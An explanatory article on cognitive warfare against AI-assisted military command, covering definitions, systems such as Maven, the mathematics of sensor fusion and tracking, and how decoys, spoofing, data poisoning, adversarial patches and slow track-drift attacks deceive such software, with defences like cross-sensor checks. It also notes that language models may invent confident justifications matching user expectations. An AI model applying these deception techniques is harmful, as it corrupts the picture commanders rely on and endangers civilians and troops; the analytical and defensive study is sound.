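# Cognitive warfare against AI-assisted military decision-making

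## Cognitive warfare against commanders and the AI systems they use

Cognitive warfare is action meant to change how an opponent perceives, judges and decides. Most writing on the subject concerns propaganda and social media aimed at whole populations. A narrower form targets a military headquarters, including the commander, the staff officers who brief the commander, and the software that now does part of the staff's work. To keep a brigade in place or make it waste its missiles on an empty field, an attacker only has to get a few officers, and the programs that sort their reports, to treat false information as true until the order goes out.

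Armed forces have always tried to deceive enemy commanders. Many of those commanders now use AI to merge sensor data, intelligence reports and open sources into one picture of the battlefield and to suggest how to respond. A deception can therefore target the AI system, the people who read its output, or both.

### What the term covers

Cognitive warfare has no generally accepted definition. NATO's *Cognitive Warfare*, a research report from the alliance's chief scientist, gives the current NATO wording, "the fight for Cognitive Superiority". The rest of the definition describes deliberate, synchronized military and non-military activities that gain, maintain and protect a cognitive advantage. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Cognitive Warfare* (2023) had defined it more concretely as activities that affect attitudes and behaviour by influencing, protecting or disrupting the thinking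 of individuals, groups or populations. The newer wording states a goal but omits the mechanism, which makes it harder to tell whether a particular act is cognitive warfare.

In *Cognitive Warfare*, Rushing, Hersch and Xu (2026) define the term as "a sustained and adaptive contest over human decision-making". They judge success by how late the opponent's decisions come, how often those decisions are wrong, and how well the opponent's trust in a source matches its reliability. They describe psychological operations as aimed at attitudes and measured by reach and survey answers, and information operations as coordinating activities across channels. They also separate acute effects, which appear within minutes to days, from chronic ones, which build up over weeks to years and change what the victim finds credible.

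Two 2026 essays from the US National Defense University focus more on the brain itself. Giordano (2026), in *Cognitive Warfare and the Changing Character of Engagement*, argues that older psychological operations tried to change what people believe, whereas cognitive warfare targets how they process information, down to the neural level. Giordano and Schmidle (2026), in *Cognitive Warfare and the Brain-as-Battlespace*, list drugs, microbes and directed energy among the possible future means, but concede that most current activity works indirectly, through what people read and see.

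These definitions differ on whether machines can be targets, which matters a good deal for a headquarters that relies on software. Rushing and colleagues treat the human mind as the contested ground and information systems as a means of reaching it. Giordano treats the brain as the target. The NATO report says an attack may also aim at "artificial cognition", and *The Strategic Necessity of NATO's Cognitive Warfare Concept* (Krewson, 2025) treats human and machine cognition equally as targets. Krewson led the drafting of that concept but writes in a personal capacity. A definition limited to human minds does not easily cover a false radar return that a program accepts and no person ever looks at. Its defenders could reply that a fooled program does harm only through the people who act on its output, which is a fair reply where a human still approves each strike. But the two views lead to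 different defences. The remedy is mostly training if only people are targets, but if programs are targets too, somebody also has to test them and guard their data.

### The charge that the name is all that is new

Krewson accepts the sceptics' main point that militaries have used information as a weapon for centuries. She bases her case on speed, reach and a better understanding of behaviour. Cole Livieratos, a US Army officer who has written army concepts on information and decision advantage, is more sceptical. In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Is Cognitive Warfare Dead on Arrival?* (2026), he points out that psychological operations have always targeted enemy decision-making, and that in a conventional war they look almost exactly like what people now call cognitive warfare. The US Congress evidently had the same worry, as its defence authorization act for 2026 orders the Pentagon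 to define the term and explain how it relates to information warfare and psychological operations.

*Ontological Foundations of Cognitive Warfare* (Korobeynikov, Davydiuk and Mokhor, 2026) reports a related objection from two scholars, Deppe and Schaal, that NATO's concept suffers from "conceptual stretching". If any activity that changes attitudes counts, the term no longer distinguishes cognitive warfare from hybrid threats or ordinary disinformation. In Small Wars Journal's *Assessing "Cognitive Warfare"* (2025), Frank Hoffman, formerly of the National Defense University, dislikes adding a label to a crowded field and doubts that "warfare" is the right word, but thinks "cognitive" rightly directs attention to the decision itself.

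Livieratos objects more strongly to the proposed measurements than to the claim of novelty. Rushing and colleagues illustrate their measures with a fictional case set in "Norland". After an ambiguous logistics incident, a task force and its host government have 72 hours to decide whether to stop convoys, impose curfews and publicly name a culprit, while an adversary floods them with deceptive material. Analysts would estimate the damage partly from time stamps in the command logs. Livieratos replies that even an observer inside the enemy's command centre could not tell how much of a delay came from the deception, the organisation or outside events, because nobody can see the decision the commander would otherwise have made.

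Krewson's own leading example supports his point. After the chemical attack at Ghouta in Syria in August 2013, Russian officials and media spread doubt about who was responsible, and the United States backed away from strikes. Krewson presents this as one of the clearest cases of cognitive warfare against military command, but she gives no way to separate the campaign's effect from the other factors in the American decision.

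The critics have the stronger argument about novelty, but their point about measurement applies more to people than to programs. An experimenter can run a program on the same data with and without the false item and compare the outputs, but cannot rerun a general's decision in the same way.

### Two aims of deception

Cognitive warfare against a headquarters may be largely deception under a new name, and the older theory of deception is useful for understanding it. Donald Daniel and Katherine Herbig (1982) distinguished two aims of deception. A deceiver may try to make the opponent more uncertain by showing signs of several plausible courses of action, so that the opponent hesitates among them or spreads his forces to cover them all. Or the deceiver may try to make the opponent less uncertain, but mistaken. War on the Rocks, summarizing their scheme, repeats the phrase "very certain and very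 wrong" to describe the victim of this second kind of deception.

US Army doctrine has adopted both aims. According to the Federation of American Scientists' description of an army manual on the subject, planners expect added ambiguity to cause delayed decisions and operational paralysis, among other effects, and reduced ambiguity to lead the opponent to make a wrong decision.

An attacker who wants to add ambiguity needs many false signs, but each can be only slightly plausible because no single one has to convince the victim. Misleading the victim requires a false story that is consistent across several sources and fits what the victim already expects. The Soviet and Russian theory of reflexive control is mainly about misleading. It concerns feeding an opponent information that leads him to choose, seemingly freely, the action one wants.

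Software may blur the line between confusing a commander and deceiving one. A staff officer who reads four conflicting reports knows that they conflict. A program that merges them into one estimate may show the officer a single symbol on a map. If the display hides the disagreement, an attack that only added noise can leave the commander confident of something false. Whether this happens depends on how the system handles conflicting evidence and presents doubt.

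### AI decision support systems in 2026

An AI decision support system is software that processes military data and gives human decision-makers assessments, warnings or recommendations. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), list six functions that such a system performs:

- It takes in data of all kinds and keeps an updated store of knowledge.
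- It generates information fitted to each user's role. An air defender might see which airborne objects look threatening and which units could intercept them, while a theatre commander might get a warning of unusual enemy behaviour with suggested responses.
- It lets users build their own displays and reports.
- It automates steps in carrying out a decision.
- It shares its store with other authorized users.
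- It connects directly to existing military systems, so that nobody has to retype anything.

The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System. The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tested it in August 2020. The test did not go especially well, but by 2022 the corps had made the system central to choosing and striking targets. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 20 people in 2022 did targeting work that had required 2,000 during the Iraq war in 2003. This is CSET's claim, based on its own analysis with the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. The comparison counts staff and doesn't measure how many mistakes either team made. With the smaller staff, far fewer people handle each item of evidence, so fewer have the chance to notice that something is wrong.

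Maven has since spread widely. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the US agency for satellite imagery and mapping, said it had 20,000 active users in 2025. The CSET paper reports that every US combatant command, the top-level headquarters for a region or function, held licences by early 2026. It also says that press reports and the US military's own statements suggest AI tools made possible the high tempo of strikes in the 2026 campaign against Iran. Livieratos puts that tempo at over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper wrote in March 2026 that such tools can turn work of hours or days into seconds, and that humans will always make the final decision to shoot.

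Other armed forces have their own systems, such as Ukraine's Delta and Israel's Gospel and Lavender. These differ a good deal from Maven and from each other, but all draw on many kinds of intelligence, usually to support targeting.

Chinese military strategists expect future war to be "intelligentized", with AI used throughout command, information processing and planning as well as in autonomous weapons. Watson, in *Algorithmic Speed and The Future of Lethality*, describes the aim as faster coherence, meaning the ability to understand and act before the enemy can put together a response. Chinese military authors also write about attacking an enemy's ability to do the same. Hoffman's Small Wars Journal survey quotes researchers who want to damage the enemy's understanding of the battlefield, and one author, Yang Cunshe, who proposes to thicken the fog of war through interference and confusion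 so that the opponent makes wrong decisions. Such writings are good evidence of interest but weak evidence of what Chinese units can do.

### Where a false item can enter

Colonel John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot and theorist, described decision-making in combat as a loop with four stages: observe, orient, decide, act. Orienting means interpreting what one has observed, using experience and expectations. The side that goes through the loop faster and with better judgment gains the advantage, and each action changes what both sides observe next. Planners now hope AI will speed up every stage. An attacker can also use the loop to work out where to interfere. For example, the attacker might want a headquarters to believe that a missile battery has moved into a wood near the front.

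At the observe stage, the battery might exist only as a decoy under a satellite, a false radio signal, or a photograph on social media. Krewson describes the armed forces as a "hard target", protected by layers of operational security and cyber defence, and civil society as the soft one. Yet Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco include social media feeds, other material from the internet and commercial data among the inputs of a decision support system, so some of civil society's information now goes directly into military systems. They also describe a cycle in which more data makes the tools more useful, and more useful tools make users want further sources, each of which gives an attacker another possible way in.

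The attacker can also hide a real battery by sending so many false reports that nobody reaches the true one. This causes cognitive overload, a state in which people have more items to judge than they have time to examine.

At the orient stage, the software combines the report with others and ranks it. Watson observes that algorithms increasingly determine which information is visible and which targets take priority before human judgment begins. The attacker may have prepared for this stage long in advance through data poisoning, which means planting false or manipulated material in the data an AI system learns from or retrieves. In Rushing and colleagues' terms, the poisoning is a slow, chronic attack that makes an acute one more likely to succeed.

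A person makes the decision after seeing a marked wood, perhaps with a confidence score and a recommended strike. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine does not flag. An attacker who has manipulated the output can exploit this bias without further contact with that person.

Commanders deal with all of this under time pressure. Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1*, note that the situation keeps changing during a decision cycle. A decision based on one snapshot may no longer fit the situation when it takes effect, and a slow decision may come too late. Planning US air strikes takes 72 hours from a commander's guidance to the start of the flying day. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want software to shorten that, for both military and safety reasons. Planners now work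 from spreadsheets and slides that stop matching each other, and the mismatches can lead to the deaths of civilians or friendly troops. But a shorter cycle would leave less time to check whether the battery in the wood is real.

In the act stage, once a human approves a strike, Maven automatically passes the target data and the fire order to the artillery, so approval is the last point at which a person at headquarters has to look at the evidence. If the attacker wanted to protect a real battery, the intended result at this stage is that no one fires on it. After a strike, mission reports and damage assessments are used to plan the next one. If a burnt decoy passes for a destroyed launcher, it enters the record as a confirmed kill, and the next round of the loop begins with that false record.

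## How fusion software builds a battlefield picture, and what it takes for granted

Almost everyone at headquarters sees the burnt decoy, and everything else on the battlefield, only through the output of battlespace fusion, which merges reports from many sensors and sources into one estimate of what is where and what it is doing. At almost every step, the software takes a shortcut based on an assumption that usually holds as long as nobody is trying to deceive.

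In the 1990s, the US Air Force commissioned a study of this weakness, *Studies and Analyses of Vulnerabilities in Aided Adversarial Decision Making* (Llinas, Drury and colleagues, 1998). It identified what information a fusion program depends on and where an enemy could corrupt it. The study used a model from a committee of US defence laboratories that divides fusion into four levels. Level 1 locates and identifies single objects, level 2 assembles them into a situation, level 3 estimates the threat, and level 4 adjusts the sensors and the program itself. Programs of that period inferred situations from stored rules and patterns. Newer systems rely more on trained models, but they still have to do the same jobs.

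| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What the step takes for granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Raw radar, radio or image signals | A report with a time, a place and an expected error | Sensor errors are random, and no enemy chose them |
| Matching | New reports and existing tracks | A track for each report | Real objects stay near their predicted positions |
| Position and movement | The matched report and the prediction | An updated track | The object moves as the model expects |
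| Classification | Images and signals attached to the track | A probability for each class on a list | The true class is on the list, and the future resembles the training data |
| Combining sources | Several reports on one hypothesis | One probability | The sources are independent |
| Intent | Identified objects, maps, knowledge of the enemy | A judgment such as "preparing to fire" | Old database entries still hold, and what looks normal is harmless |
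| Summary | Tracks, reports and documents | A few sentences | Whatever the text omits is unimportant |

### Detection

A radar records the strength of the echo from each small patch of ground or sky, and its software declares a detection wherever the strength exceeds a threshold. A low threshold catches weak echoes from real vehicles but also lets random noise through. If noise alone crosses the threshold once in a million measurements, and the radar makes ten million measurements per scan, each scan produces about ten false detections. Designers set the threshold from the known statistics of the noise, so the false alarm rate they expect doesn't account for an enemy transmitter that adds false echoes.

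Reports from different sensors then need a common clock, common units and a common coordinate system. The program also has to know where each sensor is and subtract any constant error, which engineers call a bias. Averaging repeated readings reduces random errors. If single readings are typically off by 100 metres, the average of 100 readings is typically off by only 10. But if every reading is 500 metres too far east, the average is too. Llinas and colleagues list the inability to remove such biases as a major weakness of position estimation. They warn that an enemy who inserted a false bias into the program could severely degrade it.

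### Matching a report to a track

A track is the software's running estimate of one object's position, movement and identity. Suppose the software has a track for a missile launcher heading for the wood near the front. When a new radar report arrives, the software has to work out whether it came from that launcher, came from another vehicle or is a false alarm.

Many trackers do this with the Kalman filter, named after the engineer Rudolf Kalman, which alternates between predicting and correcting. The prediction is simple:

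predicted position = last position + velocity × time elapsed

The filter also estimates the likely error in its prediction. It carries the old uncertainty forward and adds an allowance for turns and changes of speed, so a track grows less certain between reports. Suppose the prediction is now typically off by 300 metres in each direction and the radar by 100 metres. The filter works with the squares of these figures, called variances, because the variances of independent errors add up. Here they are 90,000 and 10,000, so the gap between prediction and report has a variance of 100,000. The square root of that, about 316 metres, is the typical gap in each direction.

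The program next applies the gate, the region around the predicted position within which it accepts a new report as belonging to the track. It measures the squared distance from the prediction, scaled by the expected noise:

d² = (east–west gap ÷ 316)² + (north–south gap ÷ 316)²

A report passes if d² is no greater than 9.21. The threshold is 9.21 because, if the errors in both directions follow a normal distribution, 99% of genuine reports score below it. A report 400 metres east and 600 metres north of the prediction scores 1.6 + 3.6 = 5.2 and passes, while one 800 metres east and 600 metres north scores 10.0 and fails.

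The 99% is the share of the launcher's own reports that will pass the gate, not the chance that a report inside the gate came from the launcher. Reports of a bus driving 500 metres behind would pass too, and an enemy can deliberately place false signals inside the gate. The gate also widens whenever the track goes without reports. If the typical error of the prediction doubles to 600 metres, the report that scored 10.0 scores only 2.7 and passes.

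The gate saves work. A thousand tracks and a thousand reports make a million possible pairs, and the gate removes nearly all of them before the program compares any in detail. Llinas and colleagues divide the rest of the job into generating possible explanations, scoring them and selecting the best overall assignment. They find that the program depends on knowledge of the enemy mainly while it generates explanations, since it can't select one it never generated. Designers who know little about how the enemy might behave have to let the program evaluate many more possibilities, which slows it down.

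### Updating position and movement

Once a report has passed the gate, the filter corrects its prediction. In one direction, the rules are:

gain = prediction variance ÷ (prediction variance + sensor variance)

new estimate = prediction + gain × (report − prediction)

new variance = (1 − gain) × prediction variance

With the figures above, the gain is 90,000 ÷ 100,000, or 0.9. The filter gives the radar much more weight than its own prediction, so a report 400 metres east of the prediction moves the estimate 360 metres east. The new variance is 9,000, for a typical error of about 95 metres, slightly smaller than the radar's own. Real trackers apply the same rules to position and velocity together, using matrices.

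If the errors are random and bell-shaped, and the object moves as the model expects, no other method has a smaller average squared error. The filter also takes little computation and memory, because it can keep only the latest estimate and discard the history.

The formula for the new variance does not include the content of the report, so a report 900 metres from the prediction leaves the track exactly as certain as one that agrees with it perfectly. A false report that passes the gate therefore both moves the estimate and shrinks its stated error. Good trackers check for a run of large gaps and respond by treating the object as manoeuvring, but Llinas and colleagues describe how this remedy can fail. An uncorrected bias can look like a manoeuvre, so the program switches to a gate meant for manoeuvring objects. If other vehicles are close to the launcher, their reports may then enter its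 gate, and the program can corrupt the track or lose it.

### Classifying the object

A trained model takes the images, radar signatures or radio emissions attached to the track and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. If a report was matched to the wrong vehicle, the model receives the wrong features for that vehicle.

A classifier can also make errors because its list of classes is incomplete. Suppose a simple classifier has only three classes, launcher, lorry and bus, and its probabilities must add up to 100%. An inflatable decoy launcher belongs to none of them, but the classifier still has to divide 100% among the three, and most of it will probably go to "launcher". Designers can add a class for unknown objects or a test for unfamiliar inputs, but then they have to decide how unfamiliar an object must look before the program labels it unknown.

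A classifier also works only to the extent that objects in the field resemble those in its training data. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025), a CSET brief that offers commanders a framework for judging such systems, calls a departure from the training conditions a context shift. Its example is a model that learned to find flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston. The model would not necessarily find them in images of Orenburg, Russia, or Liers, Germany, where the landscape is very different. Users cannot always see that performance has dropped.

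A high test score doesn't show what the model has learned either. In *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph on AI in command systems, Pfaff (2026) retells the story of a classifier that separated huskies from wolves very reliably by using the snow in the background of the pictures. Pfaff still regards identification as the easier case for trust, at least in principle, because an officer who doubts that the model has found a tank can look at the image.

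### Three reports about one launcher

Headquarters usually has several reports on the same question, and the software has to turn them into one probability. The standard method is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in odds form:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a report is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. If a certain radar pattern appears at 80% of sites with a launcher and 8% of sites without one, its likelihood ratio is 10.

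Suppose the chance of a launcher in the wood starts at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. Three reports arrive, each with a likelihood ratio of 10. If the reports are independent, the program can multiply the odds by all three ratios, which gives odds of 1,000 to 99, or a probability of about 91%.

But the reports might be a photograph on social media, a news article that reprints it and an intelligence summary that cites the article. Once the photograph exists, the article is just as likely to appear whether or not there is a launcher in the wood, so its ratio is 1, and so is the summary's. The odds are then 10 to 99, and the correct probability is about 9%. A program that treats the three reports as independent will give 91%, even though each ratio is correct on its own. If the second and third reports add some evidence of their own and have a ratio of 2 each, the probability is about 29%.

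Repetition can also happen without enemy action. Probasco and colleagues note that friendly platforms may flood the data stream with readings from a single sensor in one area, causing people and computers to rely on it too heavily.

The same decoy can fool several separate sensors, so their reports are not necessarily independent. Suppose that a radar, a radio receiver and a camera all observe the wood, and that each has a ratio of 10 under the figures above. The enemy has put decoys at a tenth of the sites without a launcher, which makes about ten decoys for every launcher. If the decoys set off each sensor as often as a launcher does, three matching reports still leave roughly ten decoys for every launcher among the candidates, and the probability that a launcher is present is again about 9%. This can happen even if the sensors share no electronics and all work perfectly, because the ratio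 of 10 was correct only for accidental false alarms.

Designers assume that sources are independent largely because accounting for dependence takes much more information. If the sources are independent, designers need only one ratio for each. Otherwise they need to know how the sources behave together, and ten sources make 45 pairs. They also need each item's provenance, the record of its origin and later handling, which copied material often lacks.

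### From objects to intent

Llinas and colleagues define a threat as an enemy with a lethal capability, an opportunity to use it and the intent to do so. Sensors can reveal a good deal about weapons and positions, but they may not show whether a launcher in a wood is hiding, broken down or about to fire. To judge intent, the program compares current activity with stored knowledge of enemy doctrine, past behaviour, terrain and civil air routes. An aircraft that keeps to an air corridor and matches a filed flight plan looks like an airliner, so the program can give it low priority. This is sensible, since most such aircraft are airliners, but it also shows an enemy which behaviour to imitate.

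Llinas and colleagues list several weaknesses of programs that reason from stored knowledge. Because these programs rely on the past and on doctrine, they miss innovations. They may treat an unexpected event as an anomaly instead of a clue, and they cannot detect when a situation falls outside their stored knowledge. Much of that knowledge comes from peacetime intelligence, so an enemy can corrupt it long before a war by displaying false habits during exercises.

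Pfaff opens with an invented case in which the unexpected does serve as a clue. A model flags a group of armoured vehicles because they are too widely spread for a defence and too irregularly spread for an attack. The soldiers on duty suspect a feint, or an escort for something valuable such as air defences. They have the model search for radio signals and supply vehicles that would fit either explanation, and it revises its assessment as evidence comes in. This is reasoning towards the most plausible explanation, which philosophers call abduction. Its conclusions are hypotheses to test, and Pfaff stresses that the true explanation may be one that nobody has thought of. This is the problem of the incomplete list again, but here there is no fixed set of classes that a designer could extend.

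Stored knowledge also goes out of date. Pfaff describes a layer of "foundational" data, including maps, strategic intelligence and supply networks, that changes slowly and underlies all later conclusions. Its slow change makes it useful as a common reference but gives staffs little reason to recheck an entry. A building's use may have changed since an analyst last looked at it, and outdated data are a suspected factor in the 2026 strike on a school in Iran.

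More data will not settle every question about intent. Pfaff borrows a distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. Identifying a vehicle's type is a puzzle, with a right answer that more data and computing power can help find. What the enemy commander intends to do with the vehicle is a mystery, which extra data may not resolve. Probasco and colleagues similarly point out that thousands of coin flips can establish that heads comes up half the time, but not how the next flip will land.

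Probasco and colleagues at CSET compare military prediction with weather forecasting. Weather forecasters have long records, dense instruments and well-understood physical laws, yet their forecasts are reliable for only about a week. People trying to predict human decisions have none of these advantages. The researchers want extra scrutiny for any prediction that, unlike the predicted impact point of a ballistic missile, does not rest on physical laws and directly applicable data. They also cite research that found few tactical or operational models outside physics have ever been adequately validated. Data on war are scarce, and enemies hide their rarest and most valuable weapons. In such cases, the researchers think traditional intelligence analysis, which draws on a richer understanding of the context, can be more useful than the software's answer.

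### Putting the picture into words

A language model can turn tracks, reports and stored documents into a short briefing, producing the text by repeatedly calculating which word is likely to come next. Its shortcut is to compress the material. In the example of the copied photograph, the model might write that three sources point to a launcher in the wood. This is accurate in a sense, but the reader can no longer see that the sources share an origin, or that nobody considered a decoy.

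Pfaff adds that some language models guess when they should calculate. His example is Donovan, a military planning product from Scale AI, which he says cannot compute terrain effects or rates of movement. Developers can fix this by connecting the model to a route-planning program. The problem of selection would remain, because the model would still determine which facts the commander reads.

Probasco and colleagues also warn that language models sometimes produce confidently worded falsehoods and invent justifications for their recommendations, which tend to match what the user expects. A fluent explanation is therefore weak evidence of how the system reached its conclusion. For this reason, they advise against simply giving a senior commander a tool that summarises reports for a trained intelligence officer, because the commander may lack the background to notice a missed indicator or an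 invented fact.

Wording can also hide an assumption. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, an earlier paper from the same group, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) contrast two ways of presenting one result. A system can report a 90% chance of an uprising, or it can report that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same indicators. They prefer the second, with good reason, because it prompts the reader to ask whether the present case resembles the past ones.

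### Why the shortcuts are worth having

Without these shortcuts, there would often be no picture. A targeting team of 20, the size that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report for Maven, could not compare a million pairs of reports and tracks by hand. Data are also missing most of the time, because a vehicle passes behind a hill, a satellite moves on, or a unit loses its radio link. The software uses the predicted position to maintain the track until the next report, and an old map entry is usually better than a blank space. CSET notes that commanders struggle to get accurate data even on their own forces.

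The shortcuts work best where engineers have measured the sensor errors, the objects obey known physical laws, reports come often and mistakes show up quickly. Air traffic control comes close to these conditions, since airliners fly smoothly and their pilots want controllers to see them. Some battlefield tasks are similar, such as tracking friendly vehicles or computing the path of a shell. The assumptions are weakest for the objects an enemy most wants to hide or fake, which are often the ones a commander most wants to find. A good average score may therefore be a poor guide to performance on the few tracks that matter most.

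### How people, models and data share the reasoning

Pfaff argues that it makes little sense to judge the software alone. Staff officers used to collect and compare reports and assemble the picture themselves. Machines now do much of the sorting and comparing and may offer explanations, while people test interpretations of the picture and decide how much risk to accept. The reasoning is spread over people, models, data and displays, and no one involved can see all of it.

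Above the foundational layer, Pfaff places contextual data, which help a commander understand a whole operation, and situational data, which come from the sensors and go to the weapons. The system keeps one digital "bucket" for each person, place or thing and fills it with information from every layer. An officer who opens the launcher's entry finds everything known about it in one place, but a wrong identity in that entry reaches everyone who uses it. Pfaff warns that "weak assumptions can travel" quickly in a badly designed system.

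His answer is to measure how well the whole arrangement fits the environment in which it has to work. He proposes three groups of measures:

- Representational fit concerns the picture. It covers accuracy at a useful level of detail, the display of uncertainty and the detection of anomalies, for which staffs would count both false alarms and misses. It even includes the power and radio emissions that the system needs, since these can give away a headquarters.
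- Inference fit concerns the explanations. People would score how well a hypothesis accounts for the evidence, whether it agrees with the other layers of data, whether it captures what is happening now and whether it is good enough to act on.
- Output and adaptability fit concerns results: the quality of the decisions, and how well the system learns from them and considers alternatives.

Pfaff reports no trials of these proposed measures. They improve on a single accuracy score, especially by letting staffs test the display of uncertainty. But the inference scores are weak against deception, because a false story that fits what the victim already expects would score high on plausibility and coherence. None of the measures directly covers the chance that an enemy chose the evidence, although a staff could add one by estimating how hard each item would have been to fake.

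Learning from results could expose the error later, and Pfaff accepts that a full assessment has to wait until after the decision. But that learning depends on an accurate record of what happened. If a hit on a decoy were recorded as a kill, the system would learn to rely on the same kind of evidence next time.

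## Deceiving the sensors with decoys and false signals

An attacker can exploit most of these shortcuts without breaking into the software. The radar and the program work as their designers intended, and the false item arrives the same way as a true one, as an echo, an image or a radio message. Some methods, such as the dummy gun, are very old, while others exist only because trained models now examine the images.

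### Decoys and false echoes

A physical decoy copies the features of a real object that the enemy's sensors measure. A camera detects shape and colour, a heat sensor detects a warm engine, and a radar measures the strength of the echo. A decoy that has to fool only a radar does not need to look like the real object. For example, a small drone can carry a Luneburg lens, a ball of layered material that focuses radar waves and reflects them back towards the radar. The drone's echo then resembles that of a much larger aircraft.

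An attacker can also create a false radar echo. A radar calculates distance from the time a pulse takes to return, and each extra microsecond adds 150 metres. A transmitter that records the pulse and sends back a copy slightly later can therefore make a vehicle appear where there is none. This is a form of spoofing, the sending of false signals that a receiver or sensor processes as real. The copy passes the detection threshold if the attacker makes it strong enough.

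### False positions and identities

A satellite-navigation receiver works out its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. These signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can overpower them with false ones, which is called spoofing. If spoofing shifts a reconnaissance drone's computed position by 500 metres, the reported position of every vehicle it locates shifts by 500 metres too. Averaging the drone's reports cannot remove this error because it is the same in all of them.

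Ships broadcast their identity, position and dimensions through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), and aircraft use a similar system called ADS-B. Both were designed for traffic safety, and their standard messages carry no proof of who sent them. A false message can make a nonexistent ship appear or give a warship the name of a tanker.

### Evasion attacks on classifiers

An evasion attack alters the input to a trained model during use so that the model misclassifies or misses an object. The model's score for "launcher" depends on every pixel in the image, so an attacker with a copy of the model can calculate which way to change each pixel to lower that score. Each change may be too small for a person to notice, but there are thousands of them and their effects add up. The same principle applies to radar images.

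To change individual pixels, an attacker needs access to the image between the sensor and the model, whereas a patch, a printed pattern fixed to the object, requires access only to the object. Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025), in *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, cite several projects that developed patches to hide ships from detection models that use a single source of data. They also warn that attacks tested in a laboratory often behave differently in the real world. A patch at sea has to work at many distances and angles and in changing light. An enemy also rarely has a copy of a military model and may have to practise on a substitute.

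The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* argues that military AI creates no vulnerabilities different in kind from existing cyber risks, but that the consequences change once forces depend on such systems to see and decide. For evasion attacks, this seems right when they use decoys and false echoes, which fooled people long before they fooled programs. It is less convincing when they use a patch that a person would notice at once but a model would not.

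### How a false return can draw a track away

The gate around a track can fail if false reports move slowly. Suppose the launcher is parked, so its predicted position is simply the last estimate. To keep the numbers simple, let the gate be a circle with a radius of 300 metres, instead of the region scaled by expected error that a real tracker would use. The attacker's false return starts at the launcher and moves 50 metres east at each update. If the track follows it, the distances develop as follows:

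| Update | From prediction to false return | From prediction to real launcher | Track error afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 m | 0 m | 50 m |
| 2 | 50 m | 50 m | 100 m |
| 7 | 50 m | 300 m | 350 m |
| 8 | 50 m | 350 m | 400 m |
| 20 | 50 m | 950 m | 1,000 m |

The program would reject a single jump of 1,000 metres as outside the gate, but it accepts twenty steps of 50 metres because the gate moves with the track. From the eighth update, the real launcher's echo is outside the gate. The program may start a new track for that echo or discard it as a false alarm, while the old track, with its long history and small stated error, moves across an empty field.

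At the first update, a tracker that accepts the report nearest its prediction would choose the real echo, which lies exactly on the prediction, over the false one 50 metres away. The false return is much more likely to capture the track if the real echo is missing or too weak to cross the detection threshold. A real filter would also lag slightly behind the false return, so with the gain of 0.9 used earlier, the track would be about 994 metres off after 20 updates instead of 1,000.

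A program could look for the pattern in the errors. Random errors fall east of the prediction about as often as west of it, so the chance that 20 in a row fall on the same side is about one in 500,000. But a launcher that had really started to drive would produce the same run. If the updates come every ten seconds, a shift of 50 metres each time is 18 kilometres an hour, a believable speed for a heavy lorry on a dirt road. A filter that estimates speed as well as position would soon predict the false movement, and the errors would nearly disappear. The program may then be unable to detect the deception from the radar data alone.

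### Simulated attacks on two trackers

Le and Le (2025) tested this kind of attack in a simulation in *SpoofTrackBench*. They used a radar dataset from Hampton University, simulated three moving objects and one stationary one, and added three types of false detection. A drift attack shifts the reported position by an amount that grows with time, as in the example above. A ghost attack adds detections with no object behind them, and a mirror attack reflects an object's real path across a line.

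Le and Le compared two common trackers. The nearest-neighbour tracker pairs reports with tracks so that the total distance is as small as possible, and it ignores reports outside the gate. The probabilistic tracker uses every report inside the gate and gives each one a weight:

weight of a report = its probability given the track ÷ the sum of these probabilities for all reports in the gate

A genuine report on its own has a weight of 1. One equally plausible false report, or ghost, reduces its weight to a half, and three ghosts reduce it to a quarter, so the estimate moves towards the ghosts.

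The simulation produced these distances from the true path:

| Attack | Nearest-neighbour tracker | Probabilistic tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | 77.10 m | 66.10 m |
| Ghost | 66.25 m | 77.05 m |
| Mirror | 72.10 m | 75.38 m |

The nearest-neighbour tracker did better against ghosts, and the probabilistic one did better against drift. Their average errors over the three attacks are almost equal, at about 72 and 73 metres. Le and Le suggest the probabilistic tracker where spoofing is rare and the nearest-neighbour one where it is common. The evidence for that advice is thin, because the differences are at most 11 metres and the table doesn't show how much the results varied between runs. It also doesn't show the trackers' errors without spoofing, so it is unclear how much of each error the attack caused. Le and Le had also added a trained neural network to the nearest-neighbour tracker,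 so the two trackers differ in more than how they match reports. If the pattern holds, an attacker who knew which tracker the enemy used could choose an attack that it handles poorly.

### Checking one sensor against another

Neither tracker in the simulation compared the radar data with data from another kind of sensor. Walter and colleagues built a defence that makes this comparison and tested it with the *Bauza*, an uncrewed vessel that the University of Plymouth operates. Between 2022 and 2024 they recorded radar, AIS and camera data off Plymouth. They trained a separate detection model for each source and ran sea trials and controlled experiments, in which they simulated some of the attacks, including radar jamming.

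They found that merging the sources was not enough. A false AIS message that placed an oil tanker next to a real buoy could fool a basic fusion system, because the radar and camera did detect something there. Their improved system therefore looks for the contact in the other sensors, tests whether the positions agree, and compares the ship's size in the AIS message with the size of the radar echo. A buoy's echo is far too small for a tanker, so the size comparison should reveal that the message is false.

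Each check raises or lowers the model's original confidence by a fixed amount, and the system keeps the result between 0 and 1:

final confidence = original confidence ± check 1 ± check 2 ± check 3

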